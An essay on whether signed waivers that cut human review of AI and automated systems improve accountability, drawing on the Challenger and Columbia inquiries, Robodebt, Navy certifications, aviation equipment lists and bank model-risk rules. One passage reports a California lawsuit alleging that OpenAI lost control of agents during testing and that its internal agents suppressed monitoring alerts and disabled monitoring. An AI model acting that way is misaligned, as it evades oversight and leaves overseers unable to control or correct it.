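A waiver record can help an organisation defend itself in a negligence case, where the court asks whether the organisation took reasonable care. A record made before the harm occurred can show that the organisation tested the system, listened to objections, added a compensating control and set a review date. Without one, its managers have to reconstruct their reasoning years later, and a court may well doubt them.

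The waiver record is much less useful where the law requires a particular review. If a Californian insurer documented its decision to let software deny care, the document would mainly prove the violation. It could still affect the penalty. Under the GDPR, regulators setting a fine consider whether a breach was intentional or negligent and what the organisation did to limit the damage. A waiver might count against the organisation on intent but in its favour on limiting the damage.

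A record can also show that an organisation knew about a danger and went ahead. In the well-known case *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company*, a Ford Pinto burst into flames when another car hit it from behind. The jury heard that Ford's managers knew from crash tests that the fuel system was vulnerable, and that fixes would have cost a few dollars per car. In 1981 a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant.

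Jurors may punish a company more for analysing a risk than for ignoring it. In an experiment by the economist W. Kip Viscusi, published in 2000, nearly 500 adults read about companies that had caused deaths. They tended to punish a company more if it had weighed the cost of extra safety against the lives at stake. The experiment used short written scenarios, not trials, but a lawyer who knows this research might well advise a client not to write down a figure such as "about 390 wrong decisions a month".

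Robodebt shows how much compensation can depend on evidence of what officials knew. When the Federal Court approved the 2021 settlement, the judge did not think the evidence showed that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. After the royal commission uncovered the earlier legal advice, the claimants' lawyers went back to court, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to the court's approval.

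The same scheme shows how organisations avoid creating such evidence. In 2018 an outside law firm sent the Department of Social Services draft advice that averaging was unlawful. The department never had the advice finalised, and the scheme ran for more than a year afterwards. Leaving the advice as a draft probably made it easier for officials to carry on as though the question were still open, but it did not protect the department, because the commission later obtained the draft.

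California's suit against OpenAI, filed on November 16, 2026, may test how courts treat an AI company's own accounts of its failures. No court has yet ruled on the state's allegations. The L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state alleges the July attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the complaint as accusing the company of "known testing of a dangerous product without oversight".

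Some of the state's material comes from OpenAI. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the company told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These were incidents the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that its internal agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

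OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published since the attack, and to its stronger safeguards. The state wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices, make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and impose civil penalties.

The suit could lead other AI companies to write down less, but keeping quiet also carries legal risk, because Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and that its lack of transparency hides the full extent of the violations. There is no known waiver in which anyone at OpenAI accepted the risk of running these tests with the oversight they had. If one exists, the state may be able to obtain it as the case proceeds, and how much it helps either side would depend on what the signer knew about the earlier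 incidents.

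## Why can a signed waiver weaken accountability?

Accountability is an identifiable person's duty to explain a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. A signature identifies the person but doesn't ensure that they understood the risk, or that anyone competent will ask them for an explanation. If colleagues assume that it ensures both, they may ask fewer questions about a signed waiver than about an unsigned proposal.

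No study appears to have compared signed AI waivers with unwritten decisions to cut review, so the evidence comes from other fields. The best evidence is from the space shuttle Challenger, because investigators obtained the waivers and took sworn testimony from the people who signed them.

### The Challenger waivers

The shuttle's two booster rockets consisted of steel segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint. The second ring was supposed to hold if the first failed. The designers had expected the joints to close under pressure, but a 1977 test showed that they opened slightly, which could leave the second ring with nothing to press against. In December 1982 NASA accepted that it could not rely on the second ring, and classified the joint as one whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew.

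The joint now broke a NASA rule that such systems must survive one failure. NASA waived the rule in March 1983, days before the next launch. According to the Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, the shuttle programme manager, Glynn Lunney, had approved the new classification after a telephone call, without convening the board that controlled programme requirements. Lunney testified that he had expected both seals to work in most cases. He therefore believed he was accepting a smaller risk than the one in the paperwork. Neither the waiver nor the official list of critical parts mentioned his assumption.

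A more serious warning came in June 1985, when engineers took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight. The first ring had never sealed, and hot gas had eroded it by 0.171 inches, almost twice the maximum they had calculated. The second ring held but was also damaged. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall center, responded with a launch constraint, which by Marshall's definition blocked further flights until engineers solved the problem or had good reason to conclude it would not recur. Mulloy then waived the constraint for six flights in a row, and again for Challenger.

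Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on January 28, 1986, and all seven people on board died. The leak was in a field joint, which connects two booster segments, whereas the constraint Mulloy had waived concerned the nozzle joint. Enforcing that constraint would still have kept the shuttle on the ground. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, pointed out that if the engineers' calculations were wrong for the nozzle joint, they should have doubted their calculations for the field joint.

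Mulloy had a compensating control: NASA tested the joints for leaks at a higher pressure, which was supposed to expose any first ring that could not seal. But the test blew holes in the putty that protected the rings from hot gas. The Rogers Commission found that nozzle-ring problems rose from 12% of flights to 56% when NASA doubled the test pressure, and to 88% after it doubled the pressure again. Mulloy agreed that the test was one cause of the holes. The person relying on a compensating control may be poorly placed to judge whether it is making things worse.

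### When the signer lacks knowledge or power

Mulloy knew about the constraint. Jesse Moore, NASA's head of space flight, and Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, were above him and could stop the launch, but they did not know about the constraint or its six previous waivers. The readiness papers for Challenger were several inches thick and did not mention the O-ring problem. The Rogers Commission found that there was no system requiring all levels of management to consider waivers.

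The opposite problem occurs when the signer understands the risk but cannot stop the system. A manager at the invented benefits office might know that its software handles handwritten claims poorly, but have no power to halt it or rehire caseworkers. If the manager signs the waiver, the executives who have that power can later say that someone responsible had accepted the risk.

Refusing to sign may not help either. On the night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, recommended against launching below 53°F. NASA managers challenged them, and Thiokol's managers reversed the recommendation. NASA then asked for the new recommendation in writing. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign it and continued to argue for a delay. Joseph Kilminster, a Thiokol vice president in Utah, signed it instead. McDonald's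 refusal had no effect on the launch because NASA only needed someone at Thiokol to sign.

This is strong evidence about what happened at NASA because it comes from documents and sworn testimony, but it doesn't show how often AI waivers have the same faults. Still, M-25-21 lets fairly junior officials accept ordinary risks, so one of them could easily sign a waiver for a system that only a superior can shut down.

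### Normalization of deviance

Davies (1996), in *Risk in the rules*, reports that the sociologist Diane Vaughan found the apparent rule violations in the Challenger case to be "actions completely consistent with NASA rules". Vaughan had begun her research with the common account that managers broke the rules to meet a schedule. The commission that investigated the accident had partly misunderstood NASA's vocabulary. According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, commission members interpreted waivers as a reckless disregard of requirements, but NASA had a formal process for granting them.

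Vaughan's alternative explanation is the normalization of deviance, a gradual process in which people come to treat as normal something that their own standards originally ruled out. *NASA Cultures* (Vaughan, 2006) describes how engineers found damage that the design did not allow, calculated that the rings could tolerate more, and accepted it. That decision became a precedent for the next one. The engineers believed they had fixed the problem when a flight came back with little damage, but when damage became common, they took it as a sign that the boosters were behaving as expected. Because they had followed every procedure, they were convinced that they had done everything possible to make the flight safe.

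The same thing could happen when an office renews a waiver. Suppose the benefits office accepts 388 wrong decisions a month in the first year, and the number then grows by 8% a year. If each signer compares it only with the previous year's figure, the office will be accepting about 570 a month after five years, though nobody will have approved a large increase and every form may be accurate.

A run of successes can make this worse. Before Challenger, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. That record reassured people inside NASA, but it couldn't rule out a very dangerous vehicle. By the same calculation as for the office's clean test, a true failure rate of about 12% per flight would still produce 24 successes in a row about 5% of the time.

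Vaughan's account is persuasive because it explains why so many careful people agreed to keep flying. It is evidence against the idea that the waivers were mainly a way to evade the rules, although Marshall apparently did break one by not reporting launch constraints to Aldrich's level, as NASA required. The commission also concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their recommendation "to accommodate a major customer". Commercial pressure and normalization probably both contributed, since it is easier to give in to a customer when the risk already seems ordinary.

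If Vaughan is right, honest signers are not enough to make a waiver process safe. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* quotes her conclusion that mistakes are "socially organized and systematically produced". This conclusion need not excuse everyone involved, because we can explain why a manager misjudged a risk and still expect the manager to answer for the decision.

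### Many hands

Holding someone responsible is harder when many people contributed to a decision. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands". Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, would judge officials individually, by what they caused and whether they acted voluntarily. He rejects the common solutions of blaming whoever is in charge or blaming the group as a whole. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, adds that the problem of many hands makes failures harder to investigate and correct.

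A signed waiver records who agreed to take responsibility for a risk, but that person may not have caused the harm or been able to prevent it. If the risk owner is named only because of their post, the waiver repeats the mistake of blaming whoever is in charge, even though naming someone seems to settle who is accountable.

The benefits office might approve its software with four signatures. The vendor vouches for the model, the data team for the test, and a lawyer for compliance. A manager then accepts the residual risk. If the test left out handwritten claims, the data team might say that it tested what the vendor recommended, and the manager might say that the data team approved the test. None of the four signers was responsible for checking that the test resembled the office's real claims.

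Responsibility was similarly divided in the Challenger disaster. Lunney approved the classification, a headquarters official approved the 1983 waiver, Mulloy waived the launch constraint and Kilminster signed Thiokol's recommendation. Moore was responsible for the launch as a whole but lacked the information to judge it. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, too, the lawyers who doubted the method were not the ministers who approved it. These cases illustrate Thompson's argument, but we cannot tell from them how much harm came from divided responsibility rather than from bad judgment.

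### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on one person who had little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines several well-known accidents involving automated systems and their media coverage. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator" (Elish, quoted by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers working in industry).

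The aftermath of Uber's fatal crash in Arizona partly fits this description. In 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The operator was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. She bore some of the blame, but no prosecutor charged the people who had decided to leave her alone in the car and to switch off its factory-fitted braking system.

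A waiver could have spread the blame more fairly. If an Uber executive had signed one before the company removed the second operator, investigators would have had someone else to question and a statement of what that person expected. This is a good reason to have whoever makes the decision sign the waiver.

But a waiver can also create a new crumple zone. If executives decide to cut review and tell a junior manager to sign, the manager may take the blame for their choice. The remaining reviewers could be blamed too. If a caseworker in the benefits office who reviews the 5% sample approves a wrong suspension, managers might discuss that mistake rather than the 95% of decisions nobody checked. Elish writes mainly about operators, so applying her idea to signers extends it. Her evidence also comes from a small number of prominent accidents, which show that blame can be misplaced but not how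 often.

### When the signer gains from speed

People who accept a risk on behalf of others may accept too much of it. The benefits manager who signs a waiver might meet a savings target while claimants lose their rent money. Even a manager who cares about claimants can easily believe a reassuring test when a delay would be costly. The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board may face similar pressure, since its purpose is to speed up deployment.

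The Challenger crew bore the greatest risk, yet John Young, chief of NASA's astronaut office, told investigators that nobody he knew had been aware of the weakness in what he called "the secret seal". NASA later made the sensible change of including astronauts in its final readiness reviews, but this did not prevent the loss of the shuttle Columbia and its crew in 2003. People at risk can do little in a review if the engineers presenting to them have already come to see the danger as normal.

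Another possible remedy is to have signers disclose what they stand to gain, but one experiment suggests that this could backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), students guessed the value of the coins in jars they saw briefly from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jars closely gave them suggestions. The jars contained about $18 on average.

| How the researchers paid the advisers | Average suggestion |
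|---|---|
| More for an accurate guess | About $16 |
| More for a high guess, without telling the guesser | About $20 |
| More for a high guess, and the guesser knew | About $24 |

Disclosure made the advice more biased. Guessers who were told about the payment discounted the advice, but not enough, so they ended up worse off than guessers who weren't told. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found support for two explanations. Some advisers exaggerated because they expected guessers to discount their advice. Advisers also felt freer to give biased advice once the guesser had been warned.

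Later experiments have produced mixed results. *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2013) found that disclosure had little effect on advisers' honesty. In *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), advisers could choose whether to have a conflict of interest, and more of them avoided one when they would have to disclose it. *Conflict of Interest Disclosure as a Reminder of Professional Norms* (Sah, 2019) found that disclosure could reduce bias where advisers were expected to put their clients first. Disclosure therefore doesn't reliably make advice worse, and its effect seems to depend on whether advisers can avoid the conflict and what they think their job requires.

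The adviser experiments are weak evidence that signing a waiver makes managers more reckless. A signer might feel that writing down a risk makes it acceptable to impose, much as some advisers felt after disclosing their interest. But the advisers were playing a short game for small sums and faced no later inquiry. They also made their disclosure to the person who might lose money, who could then give the advice less weight. Benefit claimants may never see a waiver, and they cannot ignore a decision to stop their payments. The experiments are still a reason not to assume that a written admission protects anyone.

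### How separate waivers add up

An organisation can also take on a large risk through a series of small, reasonable waivers. Suppose the benefits office's software still makes 400 wrong decisions a month, but the office now has three checks before a decision takes effect. Caseworkers catch 60% of the errors. An automatic search for unread replies catches half of the remaining errors, and a phone call to the claimant catches half of the rest.

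| Checks in place | Errors that take effect each month | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 40 | – |
| No caseworker review | 100 | 60 |
| No automatic search | 80 | 40 |
| No phone call | 80 | 40 |
| None | 400 | 360 |

Three managers might each waive one check and correctly estimate how many more errors would get through if the other two checks continued. Their estimates would add up to 140, but the real increase would be 360, because each manager was relying on checks that the others had waived. If the checks tended to catch the same errors, each would look even safer to remove, since the other two would cover for it. The managers could avoid this mistake only if someone calculated the effect of all three waivers together.

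*NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers* cites a newspaper's finding that the shuttle Columbia flew with twice as many waivers for flaws in critical systems as Challenger had. A member of the board that investigated the Columbia accident told TIME that many of them were legitimate. Some were out of date, and NASA later removed those so that managers could focus on real problems. The number of waivers alone is therefore a poor measure of risk. One serious waiver can matter more than a hundred trivial ones and may be harder to notice among them. The Rogers Commission had earlier found that NASA listed so many critical items that each one seemed less serious.

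The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that shuttle safety staff often accepted critical risks "without qualitative or quantitative support". If signers don't estimate the risk they accept in each waiver, nobody can work out the combined risk. Warwick reported in FlightGlobal that the board wanted an independent engineering authority to take charge of all technical requirements and waivers, which would have let people outside the shuttle programme see all the waivers together.

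### Losing the data that would reveal harm

Unlike most other waivers, one that reduces human review removes both a safeguard and much of the evidence about whether it was needed.

In the original worked example, the office's records would show 95% fewer errors after the waiver, while the number of errors reaching claimants would more than double. Someone who understood sampling would allow for this, but a busy manager deciding whether to renew the waiver might see only that caseworkers were reporting hardly any problems.

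The office would also take longer to understand new faults. Suppose an update made the software misread one type of payslip, affecting one decision in a thousand, or 20 a month. Under full review, caseworkers would find about 12 cases in the first month and might well notice what they had in common. Under the 5% sample, they would find about one case every two months. They would need more than eight months to find five, and by then the fault would have affected more than 160 decisions.

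NASA recovered the space shuttle's boosters from the sea after nearly every flight, so its engineers could measure the damage to each O-ring. They had good evidence but misjudged what it meant. An organisation that stops reviewing AI decisions may not have such evidence, and the people who could supply it may not know that a decision was wrong. Michigan discovered the full scale of the false fraud findings made by its MiDAS system only when it went back through old cases.

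Waivers are biased towards renewal because the signer has records of the staff time saved but only a partial record of the harm. A lack of reported errors after an office cuts review is weak evidence that the cut was safe, unless the office has another way to find errors.

### Is an unwritten decision worse?

Defenders of waivers can reply that the alternative is usually a decision with no record. When Amazon's engineers let an AI agent change a live system without a second person's approval, nobody had signed anything, and the company and the Financial Times disagreed about what had gone wrong. A waiver would at least have shown whether someone knew the review was missing.

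The shuttle accidents support this reply. The bad waivers did not save the Challenger crew, but they helped other people work out what had happened. The Rogers Commission could trace them to Lunney and Mulloy and question both men. Vaughan could later challenge the commission's interpretation because NASA's records survived. Her research drew on 122,000 pages of NASA material, according to Aerossurance.

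Columbia was destroyed on its return to Earth because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. Vaughan notes that engineers wrote a series of worried memos about the O-rings before the Challenger accident, but no similar series about foam. NASA had expected some damage to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles from the start and treated it as a maintenance problem, which is closer to reclassification than to a waiver. Because nobody had to keep justifying why they accepted foam strikes as a danger to the crew, few people had a reason to put their doubts in writing.

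A signed decision to drop a human review is usually better for accountability than an unwritten one. But the organisation may also have the option of keeping the review. If a convenient waiver form leads managers to drop checks they would otherwise have kept, the organisation will have better records but also more errors. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

### When a signature keeps the question open

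A signature is probably more likely to improve a decision when the signer knows, before deciding, that they will have to explain it. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews psychological research on this. People tended to think more carefully when they knew before making up their minds that they would have to justify their reasoning to a well-informed audience whose views they did not know. If they found out after committing themselves, they tended to defend their decision. Most of this research took place in laboratories, but it suggests that a manager who receives a waiver form a week after announcing the launch date will mainly look for reasons to sign it.

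A signature can also lead other people to treat an open question as settled. On the morning of the Challenger launch, Marshall's director, William Lucas, learned that some people at Thiokol had initially opposed launching below 53°F. When the commission asked why he had not told Moore or Aldrich, Lucas replied that he had seen a document, signed by Kilminster, indicating that the temperature would not be a significant problem. The document gave Thiokol's conclusion but omitted the fact that its engineers still opposed the launch. Lucas also said he was outside the formal reporting chain, so the signature was not his only reason for staying silent.

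Mulloy's launch constraint shows that people may stop questioning a risk even when they review it repeatedly. He told the commission that a constraint meant presenting the latest data before each flight and checking that the damage was within NASA's experience. This did require an explanation each time, but NASA's experience already included badly damaged rings, so a flight could pass the check without being safe. The signer should instead have had to show someone with the power to stop the launch that the next pair of O-rings would seal.

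## Which practices make a waiver meaningful?

Managers signed the Challenger waivers and followed most of NASA's procedures, so a meaningful waiver needs more than a signature. Eight practices address the failures described above: a signer with the power and budget to stop the system, independent challenge, recorded dissent, narrow scope, automatic expiry, triggers for withdrawal, a register of all waivers, and reporting to a board or the public. Nobody appears to have tested these practices on AI waivers. The evidence comes from aviation, banking, spaceflight and the US Navy, and mostly shows how the practices work rather than how much harm they prevent.

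### Aviation's minimum equipment lists

Airlines have detailed rules for flying with a safeguard missing. All of an airliner's required equipment must normally work, but a minimum equipment list names the items that may be out of order during a flight, the conditions that then apply and the deadline for repair. For example, an aircraft that will not fly at night may be able to leave with a broken landing light. Any item related to airworthiness that is not on the list must work, and the list never includes obviously essential parts such as wings and engines.

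*Development and Use of an Operator's MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023), from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, describes the system. A board of FAA specialists develops a master list for each type of aircraft from the manufacturer's proposal. Each airline then writes its own list, which may be stricter than the master list but not looser, and the FAA must approve it.

| Category | Time limit for repair | Can the airline extend it? |
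|---|---|---|
| A | Set separately for each item | No, it must ask the FAA |
| B | 3 days | Once, by up to 3 days |
| C | 10 days | Once, by up to 10 days |
| D | 120 days | No, it must ask the FAA |

The limits in categories B to D are in calendar days, starting the day after someone records the fault. An airline that grants itself an extension should notify the FAA within 24 hours, and the FAA can withdraw this privilege if the airline abuses it. Any further extension needs the FAA's approval. An aircraft that has passed its deadline is no longer airworthy and may not fly.

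The conditions must be specific. The FAA will not approve a list that only repeats a general phrase such as "as required by" the regulations. An airline might instead state that an aircraft with broken distance-measuring equipment must stay below 24,000 feet.

Anyone asking the FAA to allow a new item must also describe the next most critical failure, and AI waivers could usefully require the same. In the office with three checks, dropping caseworker review raises the number of errors that take effect from 40 to 100 a month. If the automatic search then broke down, the number would rise to 200. A signer who saw only the first increase would not realise how much the office now depended on the search.

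A benefits office could write a similar list in advance so that managers would not have to invent limits during a crisis. During a staff shortage, the list might let caseworkers check only a fifth of routine renewals for up to ten days, but never let the software cut off a claimant's whole income without review.

The analogy with AI fails in several ways. Engineers can predict the effect of flying without a landing light, whereas a caseworker may catch kinds of error that nobody predicted. An aircraft's approved design stays the same until someone formally changes it, but a supplier may update an AI model every few months. No regulator appears to have written a master list of the human reviews that AI systems can run without.

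The incentives also differ. A broken part often restricts how an aircraft can fly, which gives the airline a reason to repair it. A benefits office saves staff time for as long as its waiver lasts, so it has a reason never to restore full review.

An airline that wants to permanently remove an item needs an FAA-approved change to the aircraft and cannot rely on its equipment list. AI waivers would benefit from the same distinction between temporary and permanent changes. A waiver suits a staff shortage or a six-month trial, but an office that intends to review only 5% of decisions indefinitely should openly change its rule.

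### Scope, expiry and triggers

A narrow scope prevents an organisation from applying a waiver to kinds of cases it never tested. The benefits office might limit its waiver to typed renewal forms, one version of the software and changes of less than $50 a month. Anything else would still go to a caseworker. Airlines and banks use similar limits. The support for narrow scope is mostly logical, since a test that finds no errors on typed forms is weak evidence about handwritten ones.

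Automatic expiry addresses gradual drift, where each signer compares a risk only with last year's figure. But an expiry date is useful only if something stops when it passes. In 2017, separate collisions involving the US destroyers Fitzgerald and John S. McCain, both based in Japan, killed 17 sailors. The Navy certifies that crews have met its standards in areas such as navigation, and both ships had expired certifications. USNI News' *Readiness of U.S. Ships in Japan Focus of USS John S. McCain* (2017) reports that ships in the western Pacific routinely asked for waivers to operate without required certifications. To get one, a commander submitted a plan for managing the risk.

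Congress's auditor, GAO, found that 37% of warfare certifications for cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan had expired by June 2017, more than five times the share in its May 2015 report. More than two-thirds of the expired certifications had been out of date for at least five months, according to Navy Times (2017).

After the collisions, the Navy required several senior officials to approve each waiver. Stars and Stripes reported that the share of Japan-based cruisers and destroyers operating with expired certifications fell from about 41% in September 2017 to 3% in November 2018. Stricter approval may explain only part of the fall, because the Navy made other reforms during that period. The figures show that an organisation can ignore expiry dates on a large scale and then largely stop in little over a year, but they don't show that expired certifications caused the collisions.

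The benefits office could make an AI waiver expire automatically by programming its software to send every decision to a caseworker for review after the end date, unless the signer has renewed the waiver.

Triggers for withdrawal deal with problems that appear before the expiry date. The office's threshold of 20 errors in a month's sample is one example, and a new model version or a new type of claim could be others. In a consultation draft, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (2022) proposed a similar trigger for banks. They would set a limit on how much worse than expected a model may perform, and apply extra controls, such as heightened review, to any model that exceeds it.

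The person who benefits from a waiver should not be able to override its triggers. NASA's launch constraint on the shuttle boosters was much like a trigger, but it failed because Mulloy could waive it himself.

### How banks handle exceptions

Banks use statistical models for tasks such as deciding who gets a loan. From 2011, US regulators' main guidance on the risks of these models was a letter known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced it on April 17, 2026. They also rescinded other documents, including a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering and a booklet on model risk in the Comptroller's Handbook, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

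Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a bank generally validates a model before first using it, by checking how reliable the model is and where it fails. If an urgent business need requires earlier use, the bank should consider the model's limitations more carefully, tell the people affected about them, and choose suitable controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring. For example, a lender might let an unvalidated model decide on loans under $5,000 while staff decide on larger ones.

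The new guidance doesn't set a deadline for late validation or specify how senior the person approving an exception should be. SR 11-7 did mention timelines for finishing the work. The new guidance is also not enforceable. Regulators will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law that result from poor model risk management.

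Many of the systems discussed here would fall outside the guidance even if a bank used them. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators consider too new and fast-changing, and leaves banks to choose suitable controls for them. KPMG (2026) reports that the regulators plan to ask for information about such systems. The guidance also excludes rule-based software that doesn't rely on statistical, economic or financial theories, so software like Michigan's MiDAS would probably not count as a model, despite the harm it caused.

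Canada's bank regulator, OSFI, sets out a fuller process for exceptions in *Guideline E-23*, which covers AI and takes effect on May 1, 2027. The riskier the model, the more senior the person who must approve it and any exemptions it needs. People independent of the developers review the model before approval. An approver may accept a model with known weaknesses if compensating controls are in place. The approver may also accept one without such controls if the people responsible for it justify its use, which is a much weaker condition.

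Some firms asked OSFI, the Canadian regulator, for a grace period so that they could validate suppliers' model updates after deploying them. OSFI refused, but it lets firms have an exceptions policy for limited and specific uses. An organisation could treat updates to an AI agent the same way, for instance by requiring human approval again for the agent's riskiest actions until someone has tested the new version.

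The UK's 2022 draft was the most explicit about senior approval, calling for exceptions to be temporary and supported by senior management. The Prudential Regulation Authority's final policy statement, *PS6/23*, made the principle on escalating problems less prescriptive. *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23*, an article by the consultancy Grant Thornton, says the regulator expects banks to consider whether repeated adjustments to one model point to a flaw in its design. Similarly, an organisation that keeps renewing a waiver should ask whether the requirement is unnecessary or the system isn't ready to run without it.

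These documents show what regulators expect from banks, but not how often banks grant exceptions or whether models under an exception cause larger losses.

### Who signs and who can object

A signer needs the authority to stop the system and the budget to restore full review. Otherwise, the organisation can make someone responsible for a risk they cannot control. To return to full review, the benefits office would have to check another 19,000 decisions a month. At ten minutes each, that would take about 23 caseworkers, assuming each has 140 hours a month for reviews. A signer who cannot pay for those caseworkers, or for halting the software in the meantime, cannot withdraw the waiver in practice.

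The FAA expects airlines to plan for the parts, staff and facilities they need to finish repairs on time. An office could likewise set aside part of what it saves through the waiver, or have a standing agreement to borrow trained staff from another office.

Independent challenge helps counter a signer's tendency to believe convenient evidence. The US bank guidance calls this "effective challenge" and expects challengers to have expertise, sufficient independence and enough influence to bring about changes. All three are necessary. The Thiokol engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had expertise but lacked the influence to stop it.

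NASA's current process gives more power to people who challenge a decision. Its risk management rules, *NPR 8000.4C*, require a manager who accepts a safety risk to sign a record of the case for doing so. A technical authority, who represents a field such as engineering or safety, separately assesses the technical case, whether the risk is acceptable and whether the manager has the authority to accept it. The decision moves up one level if the technical authority disagrees, and the manager must report it to that level even if they agree.

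Reporting the decision one level up addresses part of what went wrong before the Challenger launch, when senior managers did not know about Mulloy's waivers. But it might not be enough in an organisation with many levels, and a busy superior can easily skim a report on a decision that is already settled. NASA requires this process, but there is no comparison of decisions made with and without it to show whether it helps.

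Lerner and Tetlock's review suggests that the manager should be challenged before committing to a decision. The benefits manager should therefore meet a sceptical reviewer before announcing a launch date, and the reviewer should not report to anyone whose savings target depends on the waiver.

A waiver record can include a short statement from anyone who objected, with the signer's reply, so that the signature doesn't hide the disagreement. A NASA presentation (2023) describes a formal dissent process that staff can take up successive levels, even to the agency's head. Marshall's director would have learned from a record of dissent that Thiokol's engineers still objected to the Challenger launch, though it might not have changed his decision. Staff will use a dissent process only if they believe it won't harm their careers, so an organisation that records no dissent over several years should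 not assume that everyone agreed.

NASA also requires consent from the managers of the people at risk, such as astronauts. Benefit claimants have no manager to speak for them, but an office could ask a claimants' organisation to comment on each major waiver. That would be weaker than consent, because the office could go ahead even if the organisation objected.

### A register and people who read it

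A register lists every waiver in one place, which helps an organisation notice when several small waivers together create a large risk. Each entry needs to show which safeguards the waiver relies on, so that someone can spot two managers each relying on a check the other has dropped. NASA managers must track the combined effect of the risks they accept. Airline supervisors review how many repairs each aircraft is waiting for and why any are delayed.

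A register can also grow too long to be useful. After the Columbia accident, NASA spent two years reviewing every known violation of the shuttle's engineering and safety requirements. According to *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers*, the review cut the number of waivers from nearly 6,000 to about 500. The reduction alone doesn't show how much safer the shuttle became.

Someone outside the team that wants the waiver, such as a board, should read the register. A board can compare waivers across departments and ask why one manager accepts far more risk than another. Its members need figures they can question, such as "388 wrong decisions a month, up from 160", because a coloured risk rating gives them little to discuss. A board that sees waivers only after the system is running may be reluctant to reverse them.

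Public reporting reaches people who don't share the organisation's interest in saving time or money. The Department of Homeland Security's inventory let critics question why the department had reclassified certain systems, even though the inventory left out much of the information they needed. Public reports will probably have more effect if they name a person or office that has to reply to criticism. The evidence that publication changes decisions is limited, since an agency that drops a system after criticism may have had other reasons.

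### Judging the process or the outcome

An organisation can judge a signer on how carefully they made the decision (process) or on how much harm followed (outcome). Much of the early research favoured process accountability. In *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, Patil, Vieider and Tetlock review experiments that found benefits from process accountability, but also point out blind spots in that research.

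de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, found that process accountability consistently improved people's judgment in relatively simple tasks. This advantage did not extend to more complex tasks, in which people have to consider how pieces of information combine. Deciding on a waiver is closer to the complex kind, because the danger of dropping one check depends on which others remain.

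A ten-month forecasting tournament with 1,850 participants gave stronger evidence for judging people on outcomes. The organisers judged some participants on the accuracy of their forecasts, some on their methods and reasoning, and some on both. They averaged each group's forecasts and scored the errors on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2. The group judged on accuracy scored 0.28, the group judged on both 0.30, and the group judged on methods and reasoning 0.33. However, the forecasters received regular feedback on questions with clear answers, and people who sign AI waivers may not.

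Judging outcomes therefore suits frequent, measurable errors. If the benefits manager predicted 388 wrong decisions a month and careful sampling later suggests 600, the manager should have to explain the difference. This works only if someone else does the sampling, because a manager who did it could look better by finding fewer errors.

Judging signers by outcomes works badly for rare disasters. Suppose a signer accepts a 1% chance each year of a catastrophic failure and changes jobs after three years. There is a 97% chance that no such failure will have happened by then, so a reckless signer will usually look as good as a careful one. An organisation therefore has to judge these decisions mainly on process, by asking what evidence the signer had, whom they consulted and how they answered objections. It should also look at outcomes across many waivers, including near misses, because a tidy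 process can still produce consistently poor estimates.

### What the practices cost

The most obvious drawback is delay. If an independent reviewer takes six weeks to examine a waiver, unnecessary caseworker checks may keep delaying claimants' payments during that time. An organisation can reduce the delay by examining small risks less thoroughly. NASA, for example, lets managers of some lower-cost missions limit formal risk acceptance to major reviews, unless the risk concerns staff or public safety. The benefits office could use a one-page form for a two-week waiver that affects only letters, and keep the full process for waivers that affect decisions to stop payments.

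Expiry dates create a different burden. An organisation with 60 waivers that each last six months must review 120 renewals a year, or about one every two working days. The people responsible may soon approve them without much thought. Longer terms for minor waivers would help. So would requiring new evidence for every renewal and sending a second renewal to someone more senior, much as an airline has to ask the FAA for a second extension.

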